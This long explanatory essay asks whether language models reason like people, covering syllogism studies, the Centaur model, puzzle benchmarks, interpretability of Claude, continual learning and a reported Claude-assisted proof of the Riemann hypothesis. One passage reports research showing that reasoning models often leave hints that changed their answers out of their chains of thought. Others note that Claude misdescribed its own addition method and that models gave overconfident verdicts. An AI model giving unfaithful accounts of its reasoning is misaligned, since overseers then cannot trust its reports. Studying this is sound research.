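The models may share people's errors because they copied bad inferences from text that people wrote. Or they may have learned, as people perhaps do, that believable conclusions are usually true, so that judging an argument by its conclusion is a good shortcut in ordinary life. The second explanation would be more interesting, because models and people would each have developed the shortcut for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, and suggested changing the models' training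 to find out.

Newer models show a much smaller content effect when they write out their reasoning. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on arguments about dogs, cats and the like. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it recognised 100 per cent of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61 per cent of those with false ones. The gap for invalid arguments was about 31 points, so the average content effect was about 35 points. With a chain of thought, the average fell to 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a model trained to reason at length, it fell from 21 points to about 1.

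Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a cause inside the networks, which represent validity and truth in similar ways. To get a "validity" direction, they took a model's average internal activity when it judged arguments valid and subtracted the average when it judged them invalid. They got a "truth" direction in the same way. The two directions had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the truth direction to the model's activity could change its judgment of whether an argument was valid.

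A popular theory says that people have a fast, intuitive way of reasoning and a slow, deliberate one, and that belief affects the fast one more. The models improve when they write out their reasoning, which fits this pattern, although a single network produces both kinds of answer. The evidence supports the claim that belief distorts reasoning in both people and models, but nobody has shown that overlapping representations of truth and validity cause this in people, so it is unclear whether the cause is the same.

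### Can a model of choices be a model of the mind?

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) covered much more of psychology than logic puzzles. They transcribed 160 experiments into text, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and used the result to train Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They left the original weights unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. They called the new model Centaur.

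Centaur predicts each choice a person makes in an experiment from the transcript up to that point. The researchers trained it on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialised psychological models 0.56. This means Centaur typically assigned the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. That is a clear improvement, but much of what people do remains unpredictable.

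Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. After training on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, it could predict people's choices in a version with magic carpets. It could also predict choices among three options, although its training games had offered either two or more than three. When the researchers had it play a game using its own earlier choices as input, it scored about 54 points on average, close to the human average of 53. In another game, it predicted people's moves with 64 per cent accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35 per cent. Human participants had shown a similar gap.

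Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the answers without understanding the tasks. They tested it on four tasks on which it had done especially well. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. It also beat them on all four when they replaced the instructions with an order to always output J, and on two of the four when they left only the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

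The misleading order is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript showed a participant who was not pressing J every time. A psychologist reading it would also ignore the order. The result with only the keys is more damaging. If someone has pressed the same key nine times out of ten, you can guess the next press without knowing anything about the experiment. Centaur can pick up such habits from a transcript, while the specialised models in the main comparison used one set of parameters for everybody. Some of its advantage may therefore come from using individual habits rather than from a better theory of how people think.

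Even so, Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of Liu and Ding's conditions, so its performance also depends on the task's content. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks are too few to refute the whole programme, but enough "to shift the burden of proof".

A different criticism would apply even if Centaur predicted every choice perfectly. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms that rule some things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember an event better the longer ago it happened. Centaur's design, they say, could fit data like that as easily as real data. Its failure to predict the artificial player does not refute this, because Centaur had been trained on human choices,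 and their argument is about what it could have learned from other data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related point that two systems can perform the same function with entirely different mechanisms.

There is also evidence that Centaur departs from human behaviour in unfamiliar situations. According to Science (2025), critics objected that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) compared behaviour that Centaur generated by itself with that of real participants, and concluded that the model is not yet a reliable substitute for them. A model can predict a person's next choice well from that person's real previous choices and still diverge from human behaviour when it has to build on its own choices.

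The best defence of Centaur is that it can help researchers find explanations, even if it isn't an explanation itself. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the original study's theories, but much worse than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had rated it good. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting good ratings and following the most reliable expert, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

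The explanation here is the formula, which a psychologist can read and test. Centaur revealed where the earlier formula went wrong. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) went further by having AI agents develop theories from Centaur's simulated choices. It claims, using human data from ten separate experiments, that such theories can generalise to real people. If that holds more widely, Centaur will be useful to psychology whether or not it thinks as people do.

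### How closely ordinary models match people

Most language models have no special training on psychology experiments. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, with people in 258 experiments on common sense. Many of the questions, such as how much blame each person deserves when several contributed to an accident, had no right answer.

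The researchers measured how much of the variation in people's average answers each model's average answers explained. In text experiments, the best model scored 59 per cent, compared with 93 per cent between two halves of the human participants, after a correction for the smaller groups. The best score for video was 43 per cent. Larger models matched people more closely, but this match improved with size much more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding tests did.

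In the 11 experiments with published accuracy scores, people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Better performance therefore does not explain why the models differed from people. Bad human data was not the main problem either. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, the new answers matched the old ones considerably better than Gemini's did. How closely the models matched people also varied greatly between experiments, even within a single topic, so a general claim that models "answer like people" hides these differences.

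Matching a particular person is harder still. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reason about a new research problem as a named scientist would. Giving Llama 3.1 the scientist's earlier papers hardly changed how well it reproduced their usual way of framing problems. It scored 3.02 out of 5 with the papers and 3.03 without them. These scores are rough because another language model did the grading, but they give no sign that Llama had picked up an individual's way of thinking.

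### Likely answers and altered problems

Some errors look much less human. In *Embers of Autoregression*, Tom McCoy and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of thirteen, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the sentence says, yet GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

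McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the way the model was trained. Suppose the coded letters make an odd word ten times more likely than a common one, but the common word is a hundred times more likely to appear in that position. A system that combines the two will rate the common word ten times more likely and decode the word wrongly. People do something similar when they overlook a misprint, but a person who has worked out each letter will usually trust the result, even if the sentence is strange.

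The group repeated the test in 2024 on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did far better, but its accuracy still ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely sentences to 47 per cent for the least likely. It also wrote longer chains of thought for unlikely answers. o1 is now two years old, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current models. But the pattern persisted after so much additional training, which means that training a model to reason does not simply erase what it learned from predicting text.

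The cipher result and the content effect may have a common source. In both, what is likely or believable interferes with a procedure that should not depend on it. If they do share a source, the same tendency makes models resemble people in the content-effect experiment and differ from them in the cipher experiment.

Researchers can also change a problem's surface while keeping its structure, to test whether a model relies on familiar material. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their analogy problems. Some of the problems used strings of letters, such as asking what "ijkl" should change to if "abcd" changes to "abce".

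Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models similar problems in rearranged alphabets. For example, in an alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, if "xylk" changes to "xylw", then "bfzt" should change to "bfzn". People continued to do well, but the models' performance dropped sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' skill at analogies was much less general than people's.

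Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new problems also required careful counting along an unfamiliar list, which the models were known to be bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run a program to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people did. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could identify the rule, but they were also conceding that it could not reliably apply the rule unaided. The people had managed without a program, and Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in the new alphabets.

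Tests of whether models understand other people's beliefs have had a similar history. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many new false-belief problems as six-year-olds do. In one classic problem, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the model must say what they think is inside. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still answered "chocolate". Researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when they stated that the person could see through the bag. Those models could apparently reason about beliefs but had not inferred that a transparent bag lets the person see what is inside.

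The models in these disputes are old, and GPT-6 Astra's performance in unfamiliar games in September 2026 shows that the best systems no longer fail at tasks just because they are unfamiliar. The older results still matter to whether AI systems think as people do, because they show that a test designed for people can measure something else in a machine. For example, a model may pass the popcorn test without the understanding of "transparent" that we would expect from a child who passes it.

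### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. They chose four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules, and in which a computer could check every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 and 10 disks take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river without breaking the rules about who can be left together.

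Shojaee and colleagues tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with and without long chains of thought. On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better. The reasoning versions did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning versions also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

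Some of the collapse came from the tests themselves. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues counted these puzzles as failures. Alex Lawsen pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply that began as a joke and contained errors of its own. Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of space, which is true for the largest towers. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens a move, listing them would take some 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could write one.

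But listing the moves for ten disks takes only about 10,000 tokens, and the models had already failed by that point. A follow-up in July 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, separated the two problems. Given only solvable river puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at about eight disks, even when they could work in smaller stages. So unsolvable puzzles explain much of the river result, but output limits don't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi result.

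Failure on the larger towers does not by itself show that the models weren't reasoning on the smaller ones. A system that follows the right method and gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will complete 31 moves without a mistake about 73 per cent of the time, but 1,023 moves only about once in 29,000 attempts. Accuracy can therefore collapse on larger towers without any change in method. Most people who understand the puzzle would also slip somewhere in a thousand handwritten moves.

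Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested this in November 2025, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave language models the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and used repeated votes to catch mistakes. The system solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The result shows that accumulated slips alone can cause failure on a long task. It doesn't show that the models could have found the strategy or organised the work themselves, since the researchers did both.

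The calculation doesn't account for everything in the Apple paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, yet it failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The Tower of Hanoi is common in programming textbooks, so familiarity may explain the contrast, as it does with the cipher. The models also wrote less when a puzzle became very hard, which is a real weakness. The paper established that these models were unreliable at executing long procedures and that their reliability depended on the kind of puzzle, but "illusion" is a much stronger word than those findings support.

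### Following an answer through the network

Puzzles provide only indirect evidence of how a model reaches its answers. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a second network to reproduce the model's activity using "features", which are active less often and tend to have clearer meanings. They could then graph which features influenced which others for a particular prompt. They checked the graph by changing some of the original model's activity and observing the effects.

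The best evidence for the model's two-step route from Dallas to Austin, described in the first section, comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only stored a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should have made no difference. The graph also contained a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two steps. People may well use both for capitals they know.

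Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that led up to "green". The model still produced one token at a time, but it had chosen the final word first and selected the earlier words to fit. This is modest but real planning, and it resembles what many people do when they write verse.

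Claude's two-path method of addition is the clearest counterexample to the idea that models generally reason as people do. The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 to find the last digit was also active when the model had to predict the year of an academic citation. If a journal's first volume came out in 1960, its thirty-sixth came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. The citation contains no explicit sum, so the model had learned a component it could reuse, which a list of memorised sums would not explain.

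Claude's false report that it carried the 1 resembles mistakes that people make about their own methods. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Both Claude and the shoppers seem to have based their explanations on general knowledge of how such things are usually done. People can still describe their own reasoning correctly, as a schoolchild usually does when she says that she carried the 1.

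Even a chain of thought, which the model can use to reach its answer, may leave out information that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Comparisons between models and people that rely on chains of thought are therefore based on an incomplete record.

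The internal evidence also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The second network only approximates the first, so the interventions are more convincing than the graphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model that did not produce long chains of thought. The work shows that a transformer can plan and combine facts, but not how often it does so or whether a much larger model uses the same methods.

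### Does a language model have a global workspace?

Some researchers compare how AI systems and human minds are organised overall, as well as how they handle individual tasks. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly unconsciously. Information competes to enter a shared workspace, and the small amount that gets in becomes available to all the processes. According to the theory, being shared in this way is what makes information conscious. A July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, on what they call the "J-space", has raised the question of whether language models contain something similar.

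Wide availability of information inside a model is poor evidence by itself for a global workspace. In any transformer, each layer adds its results to a vector that every later layer can use, so some broadcasting is part of the design. Global workspace theory also requires limited capacity and competition for entry, and interventions are the right way to look for these. If a set of internal states works as a workspace, changing its contents should alter the model's reports of what it is thinking about and its next actions across many different tasks. Disabling it should damage flexible reasoning much more than routine skills such as grammar.

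A model that passed such tests would share information much as global workspace theory says the brain does. It might still use that information differently. For example, a system could broadcast the numbers 36 and 59 to all its parts and still add them in a way no person does. Passing would be evidence of consciousness only to someone who already accepted the theory and thought it applied to machines as well as brains. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the theory is correct. In 2025, a large collaboration that included supporters of the theory published brain recordings in *Nature* that contradicted some of its main predictions.

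### The same verdict for different reasons

In their reply to the claim that AGI has arrived, Quattrociocchi and colleagues relied on *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, a 2025 study by Edoardo Loru, Quattrociocchi and others. People and models rated the reliability of news outlets under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts, but they weighted the criteria differently. When the evidence about a controversial outlet was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm verdict, and mentioned the lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give confident verdicts even when they received material that described the evidence as uncertain.

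The stockings experiment is a reason to be cautious about the stated criteria. If people and models can both misdescribe their methods, their explanations may differ in ways that don't match the differences in how they reached their verdicts. The difference in confidence is better evidence because it is a difference in what they did. An editor who checked only the clear cases would find that the model agreed with her staff, and wouldn't see this difference until a difficult case came up. Newer models may be better at withholding judgment when they are unsure, as GPT-6 Astra's lower, though still high, hallucination rate suggests.

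In Marr's terms, the case that models reason like people is strongest at the level of the task, where models now reproduce many human judgments, though far from all. At the level of method, the evidence supports a likeness in some cases, such as going from Dallas to Texas to Austin or choosing a rhyme before writing the line, but counts against it in others, such as addition. None of these experiments supports a likeness in physical mechanism. Results on rhymes and capitals also don't show whether a model reasons like a person about medical diagnoses or legal disputes, so those tasks need separate tests.

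## How current systems differ from people and whether that limits them

Language models do some things differently from people, but that isn't necessarily a weakness. Claude adds 36 and 59 in an odd way, for example, but still gets 95. To show that a difference sets a limit, a sceptic has to identify something the system can't do because of it. The four differences that come up most often are that language models read far more than any child hears, stop learning when their training ends, have no bodies or needs, and pursue goals that somebody else gave them.

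### A million years of listening

A child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child would need about 1.4 million years to hear that many words at the same rate. One concern is that a system that needs this much text will do badly on subjects with little text, such as a rare disease or one company's way of handling complaints.

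One reply is that children don't start from nothing. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, pointed out in October 2025 that a zebra can run soon after birth, an ability it can't have learned from experience. The ability came from evolution, and Karpathy regards training on text as a crude substitute for evolution. But the human genome has only about 3 billion letters. At two bits each, that is 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the brain's 100 trillion or so connections one by one. Part of what children inherit must therefore be a good way of learning, which language models may lack.

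A better reply is that learning a language doesn't take trillions of words. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the best entries learned from 100 million words or fewer, yet they outscored Llama, which was trained on trillions, on the organisers' tests, which mostly covered grammar and simple comprehension. The winners did go over the same text many times, which children don't do. Much of Llama's extra text presumably covered subjects such as contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese, which most 13-year-olds don't know.

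### Always the first day at work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared a current model to a recruit who is always on the first day of the job. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one badly played note and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played the saxophone either. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

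Developers could let a model's weights keep changing while people use it, but new learning tends to damage old learning. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. By the time it could add two, it got almost all the earlier sums wrong. The same weights stored both sets of sums, and nothing in the second round of training penalised errors on the first set. Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps, but each round of training then takes more computation. A constantly changing model would also be hard to test for safety.

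For now, models rely on two substitutes. The first is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from material in its input while its weights stay the same. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that this kind of learning comes almost entirely from the example sentences rather than the grammatical explanations, so the models weren't using the book as a linguist would. What a model learns this way is also lost when the conversation ends. Doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention, because every token draws on all the earlier ones.

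The second substitute is a store of notes that the software feeds back to the model. Notes can make a large difference, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but they preserve facts better than skills. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953. He got better from day to day at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he couldn't remember having done it before. A model with notes has the opposite problem, since it can look up what happened yesterday but is no more practised than it was then.

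How much the lack of continual learning matters depends on the job. Most of what a tax adviser knows is already written down, but a good nurse has learned things about her patients that she would struggle to put into a handover note. Karpathy listed the lack of continual learning among the reasons why useful AI agents were about a decade away. By February 2026 he was saying that coding agents had basically begun to work the previous December, although no one had solved continual learning.

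### Bodies and needs

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks text alone gives AI systems too little information to learn from. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, assuming two million optic nerve fibres that each carry about 10 bytes a second. That is about 50 times the text used to train the largest language models of the time. In later talks he assumed one byte a second per fibre, which lowers the child's total to about 10^14 bytes, and a larger body of training text, also about 10^14 bytes.

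Neither version shows that intelligence requires this much sensory data. Most of what reaches the eye barely changes from one moment to the next, while a page of text has little repetition. Children who are blind from birth receive no visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason. They do have touch, movement and hearing, so their case is evidence against the importance of vision but not against the importance of having a body.

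LeCun's more important claim is that a system needs a world model that lets it predict the effects of actions, and that language models don't have an adequate one. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) treats this as a claim about learning. A large enough network could represent a world model, so the question is whether it can learn one from text. Experiments can answer that, at least for particular kinds of knowledge.

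LeCun's research suggests that much of this knowledge doesn't have to come from a system's own body. In June 2025 his group at Meta described V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video of others' experience, then from 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that connected what it had learned to action. It could then guide robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories as they picked up objects and put them down. But a million hours is about 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake, and the child can do much more than pick up and put down objects. LeCun has since left Meta to start a company that builds world models. According to the French magazine Alliancy, he still believed in September 2026 that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

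Another argument is that some things matter to an animal because it has to keep itself fed, warm and uninjured, while nothing matters to a chatbot because it has no such needs. This may be a good reason to doubt that chatbots feel anything, but it gives little reason to expect them to fail at tasks, since Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without wanting to win.

### Who sets the goals

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. In September 2025 he told Patel that language models have no goals in the relevant sense. He argued that predicting the next word doesn't change the world, so the system gets no feedback on whether its output was a good thing to say, whereas animals act, see what happens and adjust. Sutton therefore regards language models as a dead end, however much knowledge they contain.

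Sutton's criticism describes the first stage of training better than the later ones. A model rewarded for solving a problem has a goal and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Karpathy agrees with Sutton that this method is crude, and has likened it to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model might write 10,000 tokens and learn only that the final answer was right. Training then reinforces everything it wrote, including any mistakes it recovered from. Developers have nevertheless obtained much better reasoning this way, which counts against calling the approach a "dead end". Sutton's complaint that the system stops learning when people start using it still holds.

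Karpathy describes developers as summoning ghosts rather than building animals. Evolution shaped animals to survive, while training shapes language models first to imitate what people have written and then to score well on tasks. He meant that people should stop expecting the models to have an animal's mixture of strengths and weaknesses, not that the models would be useless.

It is also unclear how much a borrowed goal limits a system. Most employees work towards goals that somebody else chose. A good one stands out by noticing problems that nobody mentioned, and models do a little of this. In August 2026 Anthropic described how Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but produced a smaller result that nobody had requested. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it. Claude showed initiative within its assignment,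 but a person may also abandon an assignment and spend ten years on something else. Developers have good reasons not to want a model that does that.

### A proof that it can't be done?

These four arguments concern what current systems lack. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go much further and claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build a humanlike mind by learning from data.

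They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect samples of human behaviour. Each one pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The samples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any method, including those nobody has invented yet. A program that does the job is guaranteed to exist, and Ingenia has to find one, of at most a given length, that beats random choice:

$$P\ \ge\ \frac{h}{m}+\varepsilon$$

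Here P is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a randomly chosen situation. Describing the situation takes n bits, and a person might show h of the m possible behaviours in it. If people might do 4 things out of a possible 1,000, random choice succeeds 0.4 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Ingenia's search for the program needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

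The theorem states that no method can do this in a feasible amount of time as n grows. To prove it, van Rooij and colleagues suppose that such a method exists and apply it to another problem. In that problem, you're given strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and told that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to decide which is true. You could run Ingenia's method on some of the strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If it beat chance, the first case would hold. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, given a standard but unproved assumption that some problems are infeasible to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. So, under that assumption, Ingenia's method can't exist.

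van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look humanlike in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) shows that the proof is flawed because it gives Ingenia's method labelled strings from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, when the method only had to work on human behaviour. A method could fail on those strings and still learn human behaviour well. The same reasoning applied to photographs would show that machines can't feasibly learn to classify pictures, which they have done well since 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

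Real data have structure that a learner can exploit. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and human sentences are mostly grammatical. A network whose design suits such patterns can learn them even though no network can learn everything. The idealised conditions make Ingenia's task easier in several ways, but switching from real to arbitrary data can make it much harder. The theorem therefore isn't the lower bound on difficulty that van Rooij and colleagues take it to be.

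They could reply that people can follow any algorithm, including ones whose output looks random, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts too. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning is easier if the data include what they wrote down, and without it the problem becomes artificial, like predicting messages in a code whose key is secret. I think Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, though it doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't say that it is.

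Even a sound theorem of this kind would not support the forecast about the next few decades, because it would show how the computation needed grows as situations become more complex, but not how much is needed for situations as complex as those people face.

Guerzhoy's later paper adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If no physical process could feasibly do this, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here or the standard assumption in computer science is false. This is a good reply to the claim that minds can't feasibly be made at all, but a weaker one to a claim about learning from human data, because evolution used no human data and took billions of years.

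### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a mathematical result challenged the popular sceptical claim that language models "only recombine" what they have read, and did so much more strongly than any benchmark had. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at others that all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) explains that there are 78,498 primes below a million, while a formula due to Gauss predicts about 78,627. If Riemann was right, the formula's error at a number x is never more than about √x × ln x ÷ (8π) once x exceeds a few thousand, which is about 550 for a million.

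On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. His timeline runs from October to 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

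Alpöge published no readable paper, only about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof without relying on another AI. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker is a small program that applies fixed rules of logic, and that programmers have written independent versions of it to guard against bugs.

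A week before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed what to ask about a machine-generated proof of this kind. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises his four questions:

1. Does the formal statement say the same thing as the famous problem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

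The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the group behind Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, said they had "full confidence" in the proof. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers accepted the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the certificate covers the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims a more general one.

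No human yet fully understands the argument, according to James Maynard, a Fields medallist who was "super excited" by it. Alpöge first claimed that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this was a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000. Datta reports that one team has compressed the code to some 76,000 lines. If so, more than 99 per cent of the original was unnecessary, and a readable proof may come sooner than the original's size suggested.

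### Did Claude only recombine?

In one sense, every proof recombines what was there before. The proof assistant Lean, for example, accepts only what follows from its axioms by its rules. If that is all "recombine" means, the word applies to Riemann's work as much as to an AI system's.

The charge is false if it means that models stitch together familiar passages. The training text can't have contained a proof that nobody had found, and a plausible imitation of one would not have passed the checkers. In 2024 Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney described generative models as "style engines", which capture how things are written or drawn without storing facts about them. If so, a model should produce text that reads like a proof, with no guarantee that it is one. Here Lean guaranteed that the proof was correct, but it couldn't have produced the steps. Riemer and Peter wrote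 before developers relied so heavily on rewarding correct answers, and their account fits the older models better.

The most interesting version of the charge is that Claude combined known methods without contributing a new idea. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026, before anyone knew the answer, that proving the hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. By Tao's standard, a new combination can be original. At first look, he thought the proof drew on large parts of two advanced fields, but specialists will have to read it to say which connections are new.

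They will also have to work out who had the ideas. Alpöge says the strategy came from him, and his account is the only evidence of who did what. His employer also went public that same week. OpenAI's 377 mathematical results from October are better evidence of what a model can do alone, since most came from a single prompt. But they are less famous, and as of 12 November nobody had run Buzzard's last two checks on many of them. It seems safe to say that Claude did original mathematics working with an expert, but it is still unknown whether it could have found the strategy itself.

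### Does it show general intelligence?

Chen and colleagues argued that AGI has arrived, and said that requiring revolutionary discoveries would exclude nearly every human. Claude has now contributed to something close to such a discovery, but we can infer surprisingly little from this about whether it can do the other things people can. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will still struggle to plan a wedding when they can solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

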